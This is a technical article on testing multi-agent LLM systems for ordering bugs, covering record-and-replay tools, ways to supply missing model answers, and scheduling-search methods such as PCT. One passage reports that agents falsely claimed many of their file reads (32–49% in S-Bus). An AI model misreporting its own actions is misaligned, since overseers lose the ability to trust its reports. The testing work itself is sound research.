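If each step independently has a 99% chance of repeating, a whole 50-step run repeats about 60% of the time. Ten agents with 50 steps each take 500 steps in total, and all of these repeat in only about 0.7% of runs. For a 500-step run to repeat 90% of the time, a step could differ only about once in 4,700.

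The 99% is an assumption, but it is not far from what Xin and colleagues measured. The final answer stayed the same at all three loads on 98.8% of problems for the Llama model and 97.5% for the Qwen model. If agents' steps repeated at those rates, a 50-step run would repeat 54% of the time with Llama and 28% with Qwen. However, the test used school maths problems rather than agent steps, and matching at three loads is harder than matching in two runs.

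The average repeat rate across steps can also be misleading. If 49 steps always repeat and one repeats half the time, the average is still 99%, but the whole run repeats only half the time. A tester who knows which steps vary most can concentrate on those.

### Longer outputs change the order

A model that writes more tokens takes longer, so a difference in text can also change the order of events. In the earlier simulation of the account, the refund was lost because agent A's model took two seconds longer to generate its text.

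If A's model generates 50 tokens a second, an explanation 100 tokens longer would take two more seconds and have the same effect, even if A made the same decision.

Differences of that size are realistic. When Yuan and colleagues ran models on competition problems in different set-ups, the standard deviation of answer length across set-ups averaged 211 tokens for one ordinary model and about 9,200 for a reasoning model. At 50 tokens a second, that is about 4 seconds and 3 minutes. Most agent steps are shorter than a competition solution, but the margin in the account example is only a second.

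The order of events can also affect the text that agents write. If a tester delays agent B, its request may no longer share a batch with agent A's. On an ordinary server, this can change what A writes, even though A's prompt is the same. The tester might then blame the new order for a failure that came from A's different answer.

If the tester draws each model's delay from the seed, text length no longer affects the order of events. The order can still affect the text by changing which requests are batched together. To prevent this, the tester needs to use a batch-invariant server or run each request alone.

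## Recording a run, and what breaks when the order changes

A tester who can't make a hosted model repeat its answers can save them during one run and reuse them in the next. Engineers call this record and replay. During recording, a tool saves the result of every unpredictable step, such as a model's reply, a search result or a reading of the clock. During replay, the rest of the code runs again from the beginning, and the tool returns the saved result at each of those steps.

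Record and replay is older than language models. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes uses of the method that include debugging hard-to-reproduce test failures and investigating failures in deployed systems. Agents are in one way easier to record than ordinary programs, because most of their unpredictability comes from model calls and tool calls.

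### Chronicle

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that turns one recorded failure into a test that developers can run after every code change. Developers mark each boundary, a point where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Each time the agent crosses a boundary, Chronicle saves an envelope, a permanent record of the input, the output and details such as the model version. It labels envelopes by name and count, so the envelopes for three model calls in a loop are labeled agent[1], agent[2] and agent[3].

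In full replay, every boundary returns its saved output and no model runs, so the replay tests only the code between the boundaries. In cut-point replay, the developer chooses some boundaries to run live with new code, and the others return their saved outputs.

One recorded incident shows why cut-point replay is useful. A user asked for a trade of about $1,000, and the agent read the figure as 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developers then added a cap to the trading tool. Full replay can't test the cap, because it returns the tool's old output without running the tool. Cut-point replay sends the model's original request for 1,000 shares to the new code. The test succeeds if the tool refuses the trade.

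Chawla and Koul built six such incidents, each with a faulty tool and a corrected one. All six faulty versions failed the cut-point tests, and all six corrected versions passed. Full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions, but the incidents used fixed stand-ins instead of real models, so this checks the replay software but not how it behaves with a real model.

The researchers also made 192 mutants, copies of the corrected tools with one small change each, such as ≥ instead of >. The cut-point tests detected 51 of them. A baseline that replayed every boundary could not detect any, because it never runs the tool. Of the 141 mutants the cut-point tests missed, 110 behaved the same as the corrected tools on the recorded input. The other 31 still blocked the unsafe action but changed details that the tests are designed not to check, such as a status label.

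Those 110 point to a limit of any recording, which is that it covers a single input. It also covers a single order, and Chronicle has further limits here:

- It does not capture tool calls that run in parallel, so it could not have recorded the reordered turns in Khan's ToolNode experiment.
- It checks only how many times the run crosses each boundary, so it misses a reordering that leaves those counts unchanged. Chawla and Koul suggest adding a check on the order of replayed crossings.
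- The six incidents have three steps each, with no loops, retries or second agent.

### agrepl and durable-execution engines

agrepl records from outside the agent. It places a proxy between the agent and the network, saves every request and response, and later replays them with no network access. Developers don't have to change the agent's code. In Mudasiru (2026), *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, all 250 replays across five workloads matched their recordings, and the median step took 98.3% less time. The project's own description sums up the method: "Replay is a lookup, not a re-execution." A network proxy can't see two agents editing the same local file, however, so it would miss many of the reads and writes that matter in an ordering failure.

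Durable-execution engines such as Temporal use replay to recover from crashes. Temporal keeps an ordered log of each command a program issues and each result it receives. After a crash, it restarts the program from the beginning and compares each command with the log. If they match, it returns the stored result instead of repeating the work. When the log runs out, the program continues live. Temporal has developers put model calls in "activities", whose results it stores, so a recovering agent gets the model's earlier answers back.

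Replay fails if the program issues commands that differ from those in the log. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* describes a program that draws a random number to decide whether to wait four hours. On the first run it draws 84 and sets a timer. During replay it draws 14 and skips the timer, so its next command doesn't match the log. Stopping at a mismatch is sensible for recovery, but a tester who wants to try a new order of commands would get an error instead of a result.

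Recovery can even create a stale read. If agent A crashes after reading a balance of $100, it resumes with the stored $100, even if agent B has since changed the balance.

### Where the recording runs out

Suppose a tester records a successful run on the account with $100. Agent A reads $100 and writes $120, then agent B reads $120 and writes $90. The tester wants to know what would have happened if B had read the balance before A wrote. The account is simulated, so it can carry out reads and writes in any order. The models' answers come from the recording.

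| Step in the new order | Where the result comes from |
| --- | --- |
| 1. A reads $100 | Simulated account |
| 2. B reads $100 | Simulated account (B read $120 in the recording) |
| 3. A's model sees $100 and decides to write $120 | Recording |
| 4. A writes $120 | Simulated account |
| 5. B's model sees $100 and decides what to write | **Nothing: the recorded prompt contained $120** |
| 6. B writes an unknown amount | Depends on step 5 |

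B's read changes at step 2, but the simulated account can handle that change. The recording stops applying at step 5 because there is no similar substitute for the model's decision.

The response function R gives the model's output for every possible prompt, but a recording contains outputs only for the prompts that came up, so many response functions fit the same recording. Under one of them, B reads a balance of $100 and writes $70, which loses the refund. Under another, B reads the balance again before writing and gets the right result. The tester can't determine from the recording which of the two matches the model, so they can't determine whether the new order fails.

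Two shortcuts give wrong test results here. The first is to have the tool return B's first saved answer to B's first call without comparing prompts. B then writes $90, which is the correct balance, so the test passes an order that would probably have lost the refund. The second is to replay A's write from the recording as well. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repair or Resample* that a saved success message does not recreate the change it reports. The account would stay at $100 even after A had apparently finished. If B then read the live balance, the test would report a lost update that never happened.

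### Orders that a recording still covers

Some new orders can be replayed with the answers already recorded. Research on threads has a rule for identifying them. In a correct reordering, each thread's own steps stay in sequence and, as *Optimal Prediction of Synchronization-Preserving Races* (2020) formally states, every read gets its value from the same write as before. *Beyond Per-Thread Lock Sets* (2025) explains that this keeps the program from taking a different path. Applied to agents, the rule keeps the prompts the same, as long as they contain nothing else that varies, such as the time.

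In the account example, the recording of the successful run covers only one of the six possible orders, because every other order changes what at least one agent reads. A recording of a failed run covers all four failing orders, because both agents read $100 in each of them, but it covers neither of the successful orders.

A recording can therefore expose a new failure if the bad order doesn't change what any model sees. In the ToolNode failure, for example, the model had already issued its calls when they took effect out of order. But once an agent reads something different, its recording usually can't be used after that, because the new value changes every later prompt. The same is true of the recording for any agent that reads its work.

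Nobody appears to have measured how much of a recorded run an agent still repeats when the order of events changes. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured the effect of changing the model. It rebuilt coding agents' runs up to a chosen step, then continued them with either the same model or a different one. When a larger model replaced the original small one 30% of the way through, it repeated only 3.2% of the remaining recorded actions before doing something different. The small model itself repeated only 27.3% of them, even at temperature zero, so part of the loss was ordinary variation. A changed balance is a smaller disturbance than a changed model, so the agent might follow the recording for longer.

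### Five ways to supply the missing answers

Khatchadourian (*Replayable Financial Agents*, 2026) notes that a fixed list of responses is not enough if the agent asks different questions, so the test needs a rule for calls that have no response on the list. The table compares five possible rules.

| Source of the answer | Realism | Repeatability | Cost | Bugs it can find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
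| Live model call | High | Low with a hosted model | A paid call for each new step, times many repeats | Any kind, but only as a difference in failure rates |
| Cache keyed by prompt | Exact for known prompts, no answer for others | Complete | Almost none | Those in orders that leave every prompt unchanged |
| Local model with a seed | High if the deployed system uses the same model | High on the same hardware | Computing time | Those that depend on how agents react to new values |
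| Scripted stand-in | Low | Complete | Time to write the script | Lost updates, deadlocks and faults in the orchestrator |
| Set of permitted answers | Depends on the list | Complete | Multiplies with every model call | Those that need an unusual answer as well as an unlucky order |

**A live model call** is the simplest choice. The tester replays the recording as far as it goes and then lets the real model continue. Luan and colleagues tested this on 536 failed runs from three multi-agent frameworks, without changing the order of events. They replayed each run up to the step where the failure began, then continued live. The original failure returned in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% when they reran the whole task.

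Most of these replays reused only two or three recorded steps. When they reused at least nine, the advantage over a full rerun grew to 25.69 percentage points. Live tools caused some of the remaining variation. In one case, Wikipedia answered the original request but returned a "too many requests" error for the replayed one.

With live calls, a single failure proves little, because the model might have failed in the original order too. The tester has to run both orders many times and compare the failure rates. To have an 80% chance of telling a 10% rate from a 30% one, they would need roughly 60 runs of each order. They should also compare the agents' actions. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, three runs all ended with the decision to quarantine a record, but only one included a call to the tool that escalates the record to a human.

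**A cache keyed by prompt** looks up each request by its full text and settings, and returns an answer only if both match exactly. This avoids the false pass in the account example, since a prompt containing $100 doesn't match one containing $120. Bernstein's *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)* describes a working version that aborts the run on a new prompt or a reordered tool result.

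Model providers attach random identifiers to tool calls, which would make every prompt look new under exact matching. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) explains that its recorder standardises these identifiers before matching. Looser matching, which agrepl's developers list on their roadmap, could cause the opposite problem by treating two prompts that differ only in a balance as the same. An ordering test needs to detect that difference.

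A repeated prompt can also get the wrong saved answer. If a run sends the same prompt twice, Bernstein's cache returns the first saved answer and then the second, so two agents with identical prompts would swap answers if the tester swapped their order. Adding the agent's name to the cache key would prevent this.

A cache is much more useful if new answers can be added to it. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system with a strict mode, which reports an error at the first difference, and a permissive mode, which makes a live call for a new prompt and records the answer. If a tester keeps these answers in one cache for all orders, each prompt gets a live answer once and the cached answer after that. The cache gradually fills in a response function, even if the hosted model's answers aren't reproducible. Each order needs live calls only for its new prompts, though an early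 change can make nearly all of them new.

**A local model with deterministic inference** can answer any prompt repeatably. The formal basis comes from *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), which separates the model's calculation from the random noise used in sampling. With the noise fixed, the output for a different prompt follows with no further chance involved. In the method the paper uses, the software adds a random number gᵢ to the score of each possible token and picks the token with the highest total:

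yᵢ/T + gᵢ

Here yᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature. If the tester keeps every gᵢ the same and changes only the prompt, any change in the output comes from the prompt.

The tester still has to choose the seed that produces this noise. A seed calculated from the prompt is simple and makes R depend only on the prompt, not on which agent asks or when. But changing $120 to $100 then also changes the noise, so B's answer may differ for reasons unrelated to the balance. A seed based on the agent's name and step number keeps the noise the same, but this only partly solves the problem, because once one output has an extra word, the later random numbers no longer line up with the same words. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) leaves this problem for future work.

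Shah also reports that a local model replays exactly with a fixed seed if it handles one request at a time. That is slow with many agents. vLLM's batch-invariant mode is designed to make outputs independent of both batch size and request order, which an ordering test needs. SGLang's deterministic mode gives every request the seed 42 unless the tester supplies another.

If the deployed system uses a hosted model, the local model is only a substitute. In Gonuguntla's experiment, about three quarters of the early switches between models led to a different action at the first step. A failure found with a local model may still come from a real fault in the locks or the orchestrator, but a test that finds no failures is weak evidence of how the hosted model would have reacted.

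**A scripted stand-in** replaces the model with a rule such as "write the balance you read, minus $30". Unlike a recording, the rule works for any balance, so it can answer at step 5. Scripts take so little compute that testers can run them in millions of orders, but they may exaggerate failures that a real agent would notice and repair.

**A set of permitted answers** replaces the single answer with a list. On seeing $100, B might write $70, read the balance again or ask a person for help. The test branches and tries all three, as TraceFix does with agents' choices in a simplified model. This can find a failure that needs both an unlucky order and a rare response. But with three possible answers at each of ten model calls, every order has up to 59,049 versions. Some of the failures found will depend on answers that the real model would never give, so someone has to check each failure.

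A team that uses a hosted model could sensibly use scripts to search many orders cheaply, then use a growing cache to check whether the real model fails in the suspicious ones. The scripts would miss failures that depend on what a model writes, but a smaller search with the cache or a local model could look for some of those.

### Reproducing a known failure

Replay works best when the failure is already in the recording. Every prompt leading up to it has a saved answer, so a developer can repeat the failure without calling the model again, add more logging and look at each step. Someone else can do the same on another computer.

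Replaying a failed run can also partly check a fix. Suppose developers prevent the lost update by rejecting any write based on an old balance. In the replay, A writes $120 and the test can confirm that the system now rejects B's attempt to write $70. But B then has to read $120 and decide again, and the failed run contains no answer to that prompt. Checking that B recovers properly requires one of the five substitutes.

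Recordings also go out of date, and Docker advises developers to delete a recording and make a new one when an agent's instructions change significantly. The new recording will probably miss an ordering failure unless the tester has saved the order of steps and can force the system to follow it. Luan and colleagues' tool records the order but lets the system's own scheduler control it, and the tool stops if the requests no longer match the recording.

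Finding a new failure is harder because someone has to trigger it before a tool can record it. This problem limited rr, a record-and-replay tool for ordinary programs. O'Callahan (2016) admitted in *Introducing rr Chaos Mode* that rr had mainly sped up debugging of failures that were already fairly easy to reproduce, because intermittent ones often didn't appear during recording. The developers responded by adding chaos mode, which varies thread scheduling while rr records.

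Max Hirschhorn of the database company MongoDB then tried rr on 18 intermittent test failures, running each test 1,000 times with and without chaos mode. Developers had already learned to trigger 13 of the failures by studying them and inserting pauses at the right places, according to *Experimental Data On Reproducing Intermittent MongoDB Test Failures With rr Chaos Mode* (O'Callahan, 2019). rr reproduced nine of those 13 and none of the other five.

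## Choosing which orders to try

rr's chaos mode keeps no record of which orders it has tried. In schedule exploration, the test's own scheduler makes every choice, so a tester can avoid repeating orders and, with some methods, calculate the chance of missing a failure. The fourth premise depends on how far such a search can get at an affordable price.

### Systematic search

The most thorough approach is to try every order. Researchers had long done this for simplified models of concurrent systems. *Software Model Checking* (Godefroid, 2003) explains how to do it for real programs, such as communication protocols written in C or C++. The tool, VeriSoft, runs the program once and records which other processes could have run at each scheduling point. It then finds the last point with an untried choice, reruns the program from the start to that point, and takes that choice.

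On the account with $100, the first run might be "A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes". The last point with an untried choice comes right after A's read, so the second run has B read at that point. If A writes next and B writes last, the balance ends at $70, so the search finds the lost update on its second run.

Each rerun has to repeat the steps before the changed choice exactly. A cache keyed by prompt makes this possible with little extra computation. But the search is depth-first, which means it changes the latest choices first. When a run is long, the search can use up its whole budget on different endings and never vary the beginning.

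Chess, the tool that Musuvathi and colleagues used on the hanging Microsoft test, limits the number of preemptions instead. A preemption is a switch away from a thread that could have continued. The tool tries all the schedules with no preemptions, then all those with one, then two. For two agents that take k steps each and never wait for each other, the number of schedules with at most two preemptions is

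2 + 2(k − 1) + 2(k − 1)²

The first term counts the two serial orders. The second counts the ways to pause one agent partway through while the other does its whole job, and the third counts the ways to pause each agent once. If each agent takes 100 steps, the total is 19,802 schedules, out of about 9 × 10^58 possible interleavings. The lost update needs only one preemption, because B can read and write while A is paused between its own read and write.

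If such a search covers every schedule with up to c preemptions and finds no bugs, it also guarantees that any remaining bug needs at least c + 1 preemptions to occur (Thomson, Donaldson and Betts, *Concurrency Testing Using Controlled Schedulers*, 2015).

That guarantee is less reassuring for agents, because agents that start together switch back and forth all the time. In a schedule with few preemptions, one agent pauses while another does a large part of its job. The five philosophers deadlock only if four of them are stopped after picking up one fork, which takes four preemptions. A search limited to two preemptions would miss this deadlock, even though Gemini 2.5 Flash reached it in most simultaneous episodes.

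Chess saves further effort by switching threads only at synchronisation operations, such as taking a lock. Bindal, Bansal and Lal object that this isn't fully general, because many systems deliberately avoid explicit synchronisation. Agents that edit shared files often use no locks, so a tester has to allow switches at ordinary reads and writes too.

### Skipping orders that make no difference

If two neighbouring steps don't affect each other, a search needs to try them in only one order. Testers call this partial-order reduction. Two steps are independent if swapping them leaves the system in the same state and neither can prevent the other from happening. In the account example, the two reads are independent, so the six orders fall into four groups. Each serial order is its own group, and the other four orders form one group that ends at $70 and one that ends at $120.

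The gain can be enormous. Suppose two agents take 100 steps each, but only three of each agent's steps touch shared state. The private steps can go anywhere without changing the result, so only the order of the six shared steps matters:

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

That is 20 orders instead of 9 × 10^58, and fewer still if some of the six are reads.

Using this requires knowing what each step might touch, including steps that haven't happened yet. One technique looks for a set of possible next steps that nothing outside the set can interact with, and tries only those. Another records which steps it has already tried from a given point, so that it doesn't repeat them later in an equivalent order. Both work well for programs with a known structure, such as processes that communicate over fixed channels.

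Agents have much less structure, partly because they read broadly. When agent A listed the services on the Kubernetes cluster, its result depended on every service that another agent might create, delete or rename. A search through a codebase can depend on every file. If ten of each agent's steps touch shared state instead of three, the number of possible orders rises from 20 to 184,756. With 20 such steps per agent, it is about 138 billion.

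It is also hard to tell what an agent has read. Server logs can miss much of it, and agents' own reports are unreliable. In *S-Bus*, a model judge put the share of claimed reads that were false at 32%, and human reviewers put it at 49%. A falsely claimed read only makes the search try orders it could have skipped, but if an agent leaves out something it did read, the search could skip an order that fails.

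Tracing the tool calls themselves is more promising. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that starts a coding agent's likely next tool calls early, in isolated copies of the workspace. The software traces what each call depends on and changes, and keeps the result only if nothing relevant has changed in the meantime. Its purpose is speed, and the gain was about 30% on three benchmarks, but a tester could use the same traces to see which tool calls are independent.

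The order of messages also changes the prompt, a problem that tracing can't solve. An ordinary program might file incoming messages by sender and end up in the same state whichever arrives first. An agent reads them as one piece of text, and *MOC* (2026) notes that a message's position can affect how the model attends to it and what the model answers. Strictly speaking, no two messages to the same agent are independent. Five messages that arrive while an agent is generating can appear in its next prompt in 120 different orders.

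It is less clear how often this changes an outcome. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that a group of agents built on a small Llama model approved between about 37% and 96% of the same 5,760 applications, depending only on the order the agents took part in. In *Everyone Contributes! Incentivizing Strategic Cooperation in Multi-LLM Systems* (2025), three small models answered general-knowledge questions one after another and scored between 48% and 78% across the six possible orders. But the two lowest scores came when the smallest model went last, and the other four scores were all between 74% and 78%. Both experiments rearranged whole roles in a sequence, which is a much bigger change than swapping two messages.

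*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) freezes everything up to one message, then gives the next agent the original message, nothing, or a neutral placebo in the same format. On synthetic tasks designed so that the message contained information needed for a safe first step, delivering it raised safe completion by 74.2 percentage points. A message that arrives after the agent has acted affects that action no more than a missing message would, so the order of delivery and action can matter a great deal.

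A designer could restore some independence by having the orchestrator deliver messages in batches, sorted by sender. Any order of arrival within a batch would then produce the same prompt. The tester can rely on this only if the deployed system sorts its messages too.

### Probabilistic concurrency testing

Choosing the order at random doesn't require knowing which steps are independent, but tossing a coin at each step can make some failures very unlikely to appear. Suppose agent A deletes a temporary file at its 20th step, and agent B needs the file at its first. The failure appears only if A takes 20 steps before B takes one. A scheduler that tosses a coin to pick the agent for each step would produce this order about once in a million runs.

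In *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010) propose far less randomness. Their method, probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT), gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't blocked. In the file example, A gets the higher priority half the time, so the failure appears in half of all runs.

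The method relies on bug depth, the smallest number of ordering constraints sufficient to produce the failure. The deleted-file bug has depth 1, because A's deletion only has to come before B's read. The lost update has depth 2. A deadlock in which several agents wait for one another in a circle has a depth equal to the number of agents, so the deadlock among the five philosophers has depth 5.

An agent's checks can increase the depth. Suppose agent A marks a plan as ready just before writing it, and agent B uses the plan only if it sees the mark. For the failure to occur, B must check for the mark after A sets it and try to use the plan before A has written it, which makes two constraints instead of one.

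To look for bugs of depth d in a run with n agents and at most k steps in total, the scheduler does the following:

1. It gives the agents random priorities.
2. It picks d − 1 change points at random among the k steps.
3. At each step, it runs the agent with the highest priority that isn't waiting for something. At a change point, it drops the agent that has just moved below all the agents that still have their starting priorities.

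In the account example, n is 2, k is 4 and d is 2. Suppose A starts with the higher priority and the change point falls on step 1. A reads $100 and its priority drops below B's. B then reads $100 and writes $70, and A writes $120, so the fee is lost. If the change point falls on any other step, the balance is correct. When B starts with the higher priority, the balance is also wrong only if the change point falls on step 1, so one run in four fails.

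The guaranteed chance is lower, because it has to cover the worst case. Take a lost update between A and B in a larger group:

- B must start with the lowest priority of all, which has a chance of 1/n. Ranking below A is not always enough, because A might be waiting for a third agent, and if B outranked that agent it could go ahead too early.
- The change point must fall exactly on A's read, which has a chance of at least 1/k.

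Each further constraint needs one more change point in the right place, so the chance of finding a bug of depth d in one run is at least

1 / (n · k^(d−1))

To prove the general case, Burckhardt and colleagues compare their scheduler with an imaginary one that knows the constraints and lowers the right thread's priority at the right moment. The two produce the same schedule whenever the real scheduler's random choices match the imaginary one's, and the formula gives the minimum chance of a match. When applied to agents, the proof assumes that the response function stays fixed, so the guarantee is weaker if a model's answers vary randomly.

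If each run has a chance p of finding the bug, the number of runs needed for 95% confidence is

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The table applies this to four agents that take 100 steps in total. Its figures are based on assumptions that a run with a real model costs $1 (50 model calls at two cents each) and that a run with scripted agents takes a tenth of a second.

| Bug depth | Guaranteed chance per run | Runs for 95% confidence | Cost with a real model | Time with scripts |
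| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 11 | $11 | about 1 second |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | about 1,200 | $1,200 | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 1 in 40,000 | about 120,000 | $120,000 | 3.3 hours |

A team could reasonably test to depth 2 with a real model before a major release. Most teams can't test to depth 3 unless they use scripts or a cache.

The proof also implies that a tester can do without the randomness. Each bug of depth 2 has at least one combination of a lowest-priority agent and a change point that is certain to trigger it. There are 4 × 100 = 400 combinations, so trying each one once costs $400 and finds every bug of that depth, as long as the agents' answers are repeatable. Doing the same for depth 3 takes 40,000 runs.

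Reducing k helps even more. If only 24 of the 100 steps touch shared state and the scheduler puts change points only there, reaching 95% confidence at depth 3 takes about 6,900 random runs instead of 120,000. Burckhardt and colleagues reduced k in a similar way by counting only synchronisation operations. They also noticed that many programs start several threads, wait for them all to finish and then start more, so k only needs to count the steps in the busiest phase. Many agent systems work in similar rounds, with a lead agent that hands out tasks and waits for the results.

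### How the guarantee compares with practice

PCT often does far better than its guarantee. Burckhardt and colleagues ran it a million times on each of several programs with known bugs. The table shows its results for the three bugs of depth 2, along with the results of a million runs under heavy load and of a method that inserts random pauses.

| Program | Guaranteed by PCT | Measured with PCT | Random pauses | Heavy load |
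| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PBZIP2, a file compressor | 0.01% | 70.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Work-stealing queue | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Dryad, a data-processing system | 0.002% | 16.4% | 0 | 0 |

At the measured rates, 95% confidence would take 3 runs for PBZIP2, 17 for Dryad and about 1,500 for the queue. The difference arises because most bugs can appear in more than one way. The change point may fall anywhere within a range of steps, either thread may be the one that pauses, or the faulty code may run many times in one test.

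Agents probably benefit from the first of these. If an agent reads a file early, makes ten other tool calls and then writes, a change point on the read or any of the ten calls leaves the agent with a stale value when it writes. But most of that advantage disappears if the agent rereads the file just before writing.

### Systems that communicate by messages

PCT gives priorities to threads. This fits poorly when agents mostly send messages, since one agent can have many messages waiting that could arrive in any order. Ozkan and colleagues extended the method to message-passing systems in 2018. Their algorithm sorts events into chains, where each event can happen only after the one before it, and gives the priorities to the chains. The chance of finding a bug of depth d is at least

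1 / (w² · m^(d−1))

where m is the number of events and w is the largest number of events that could all happen in any order relative to one another.

With 100 events and a w of 4, reaching 95% confidence takes about 4,800 runs at depth 2 and 480,000 at depth 3, four times as many as in the table for threads. A team in which one agent broadcasts to ten others has a w of at least 10, which makes the bound much weaker. But the algorithm builds its chains while the system runs, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which messages agents will send.

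### Random against systematic search

Thomson and colleagues compared the main methods on 49 small programs with known bugs and allowed up to 100,000 schedules for almost all of them.

| Method | Programs in which it found the bug |
| --- | --- |
| PCT, set to depth 3 | 48 |
| Delay bounding | 45 |
| Random choice at every step | 43 |
| Preemption bounding | 38 |
| Depth-first search | 33 |

Delay bounding starts from a fixed scheduler and limits how often a run may depart from that scheduler's choices. Surprisingly, plain random choice beat the preemption limit that Chess uses, and with budgets of 10 to 1,000 schedules it found up to six more bugs than delay bounding. The researchers had included random choice only as a baseline, after a reviewer suggested it.

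This is partly because many of the programs had bugs that were easy to expose. Random choice exposed the bug at least half the time in 18 of them, and every time in eight of those. A later comparison, described in *Experimental Setup*, left out 11 programs from the same collection because their bugs always appeared. The bug in the account example is also easy to expose. Choosing each step by coin toss loses an update in half of all runs, twice as often as PCT.

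Small depths seem common. Bounding methods found 45 of the 49 bugs, and 44 of these needed at most two preemptions. But the collection excludes the programs most like an agent system. The researchers had to leave out eight that used features such as network communication or multiple processes, because most tools couldn't control them.

For short agent runs with a few shared steps, a tester could start with random choice, the easiest method to build. PCT is worth adding when a failure might occur only if one agent gets far ahead of another, as in the deleted-file example.

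### Fray and REINS

Newer tools make these methods easier to apply, or use a language model to decide where to look. *Fray* (2025) describes a tool that controls the order of threads in programs that run on the Java platform. It doesn't replace the program's own locks, so developers can use it on existing tests. On 53 programs with known bugs, its random search found 70% more bugs than JPF, an older Java tool, and 77% more than rr's chaos mode. Its developers also ran it on 2,655 existing tests to show that it works on ordinary software.

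*REINS* describes a tool in which a language model guides the scheduler. The model watches which variables the threads share during a few ordinary runs, reads the relevant code and guesses what could go wrong. It then writes a plan, a short list of events that must happen in a certain order, sometimes with a condition on a variable's value. The scheduler pushes the run towards the plan and otherwise chooses at random. If nothing fails, the model revises the plan or drops the guess.

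One of the bugs it found was in SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. A thread removed the last block of code from a list, but before it could set a flag meaning "no code here", a second thread added a new block. The first thread then set the flag based on the old count. The model's first plan specified only that order, and nothing went wrong, because the second thread added another block, which corrected the flag before anything read it. The second plan put a read before that correction, and the program crashed.

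The researchers compared the tool with five other methods, giving each five hours per program. SURW samples evenly from the possible orders of a chosen subset of events, and RFF looks for runs in which reads get their values from different writes than in earlier runs.

| Method | Bugs found in 52 mostly small programs | Bugs found among 1,500 planted in larger ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *REINS* | 48 | 769 |
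| SURW | 46 | 731 |
| RFF | 47 | 645 |
| PCT, depth 10 | 43 | 489 |
| Random choice | 35 | 439 |
| PCT, depth 3 | 44 | 413 |

Each method ran only once, so the small differences mean little. PCT at depth 3 did worse than random choice on the larger programs, though it did better on the small ones. Each of the larger programs contained 20 planted bugs, and some appeared only after a variable had built up a particular value over many switches between threads. PCT may have missed these because at depth 3 it makes only two priority changes per run.

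On the 52 programs, the model-guided tool took a median of 7 minutes to trigger a bug, which was 100 to 1,000 times slower than the other methods. But it never needed more than about 100 schedules, while the others sometimes needed between 1,000 and 10,000. Runs of threaded programs cost almost nothing, so for easy bugs, saving runs doesn't justify the extra time. It could be justified for agents, because at $1 a run, 10,000 schedules would cost $10,000, while 100 would cost $100 plus the cost of the model's reasoning.

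Nobody has built a version for agents, and the current tool detects only crashes, hangs and failed assertions. A lost refund causes none of these, so a tester would have to add a check that the balance ends at $90.

These methods can only reorder steps that occur during a test. If the test tasks never bring two agents to the same record, no schedule will expose a conflict over it. No method found much more than half of the planted bugs, partly because some bugs needed input that the tests didn't include. *ConCovUp* (Cai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write tests that make threads access the same data. Across nine software libraries, its tests covered 68.1% of the pairs of conflicting reads and writes, compared with 36.6% for tests written by an ordinary coding agent. Someone testing an agent system could similarly ask a model to write pairs of tasks that touch the same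 records.

### Where the scheduling points belong

An agent changes nothing shared while its model generates, so by the logic of partial-order reduction a test needs no scheduling points inside that phase, however many tokens the model produces. The points belong around it:

- when the software assembles the agent's prompt, which fixes the messages and tools the model will see
- when each tool call reads or changes shared state
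- when the result of a tool call comes back, especially if several calls run at once
- when a message arrives, including an approval or a stop
- when a timeout or a lock expires

Long tool calls need more than one point where another agent's actions can be scheduled. A command that runs a project's tests may read hundreds of files over several minutes, and another agent can change some of them partway through.

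Using too many scheduling points also increases the number of test runs needed. Under PCT's bound, doubling the number of points, k, doubles the number of runs at depth 2 and quadruples it at depth 3. It is safe to omit scheduling points for reads and writes in an agent's private folder.

When a scheduler runs agents by priority, an agent that keeps checking for a message can hold the highest priority forever, so the agent that should send the message never runs. Burckhardt and colleagues had the same problem with threads that wait in a loop, so their scheduler occasionally lowers the priority of a thread that seems to make no progress.

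A low priority can also keep one agent waiting while the others take 75 steps. If each step takes 10 seconds, the agent waits over 12 minutes, and a timeout in the real system might have ended the task by then. A tester should therefore work out the delay that a failing order implies and check whether it could happen.

### Tests on agent systems so far

No published study appears to have run PCT or a systematic search over interleavings with agents driven by live models. *Building frontrun with Claude*, a 2026 blog post, illustrates the idea in ordinary code, using a toy program with no agents. Two threads change one account balance, and a Python tool finds the lost update after two interleavings and reproduces it in ten out of ten replays.

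*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests real agent applications but doesn't control their interleavings. Its tool randomly changes the user's input, the agents' descriptions and the sequence in which the agents start. In 16 open-source applications, it found 61 failures specific to multi-agent systems. One occurred in a video-making program whose settings forbade any agent to speak twice in a row, so the last agent could never announce that the work was finished, whatever the order of events. The tool covered 96.9% of the agent interactions it had identified, but this figure measures which agents follow one another, not how their reads and writes interleave.

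Khan tested programs with and without protection against phantom tools, causal cascades and reordered effects, using schedules designed to cause these failures. The targeted failure occurred in all 1,000 runs without protection and in none with it. The programs contained no language model. Because Khan chose the bad orders in advance, the tests show that the protection works but not that a search would have found those orders.

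*RECEIPT* (2026) comes closer to a full search. It describes rules for agents that operate running programs through a terminal, where a program may exit just as the agent replies to it. Two checkers explored every interleaving of a simplified model of the system. Without the rules, they found violations of five of its seven required properties. The researchers then forced real programs into orders that the rules forbid, again without a language model. They reproduced violations of four of the seven properties when they removed the relevant rule, and the same tests passed when they restored it.

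## Checking every order of a simplified protocol

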